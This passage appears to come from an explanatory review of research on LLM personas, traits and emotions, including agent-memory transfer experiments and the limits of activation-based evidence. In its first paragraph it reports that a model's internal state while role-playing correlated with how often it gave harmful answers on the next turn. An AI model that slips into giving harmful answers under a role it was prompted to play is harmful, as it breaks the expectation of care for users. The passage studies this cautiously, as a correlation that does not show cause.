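*The Assistant Axis* tests whether a model's internal state predicts its later behavior, but the behavior is harmful answers rather than emotional reactions. The model's internal state while it answered an unrelated question, playing a role, correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers on the next turn. The role was still in the prompt on that turn, so the correlation doesn't show that the internal state caused the harmful answers.

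*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy et al., 2026) measured traits and emotions in 50 agents with different personas that communicated freely in ten runs of a simulated world. The agents' scores on personality questionnaires predicted their average expression of 199 out of 241 traits, but only 2 out of 11 emotions.

This is evidence that those personas had little effect on the agents' emotional baseline. It is much weaker evidence about reactivity, because the scores are averages over whole runs in which the agents encountered different stimuli. Some emotional differences may also have counted as traits, since *The Assistant Axis* includes "calm" and "bitter" in a similar list of traits.

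In a smaller experiment, Alisch and colleagues gave four agents another agent's memory and conversation history but left their persona prompts unchanged. On average, the agents' emotional expression moved 86 percent of the way towards the other agent's, and their trait expression moved 53 percent. In two agents that received a new persona prompt but kept their own history, trait expression hardly moved.

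The percentages are very uncertain because there were so few agents, all from one simulated world. The other agent had also written its memories in character, so its history contained some of its persona. Even so, changing only the prompt of an agent with a long history may have little effect because the old history still shapes its replies.

### Limits of internal evidence

Reading or steering activations requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside researchers have that access for open models but usually not for the commercial models that many agents use. Alisch and colleagues scored the agents' text by running it through other models. This method can work for any agent whose text is available, but it measures how those other models represent the text rather than the agent's own activations.

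Each base model needs its own directions, because the same position in the list of activations can mean different things in different models. Scores from different base models aren't comparable either.

A high fear score doesn't show that an agent feels afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply any subjective experience, and the same directions also activate when a user or a character in a story is afraid.
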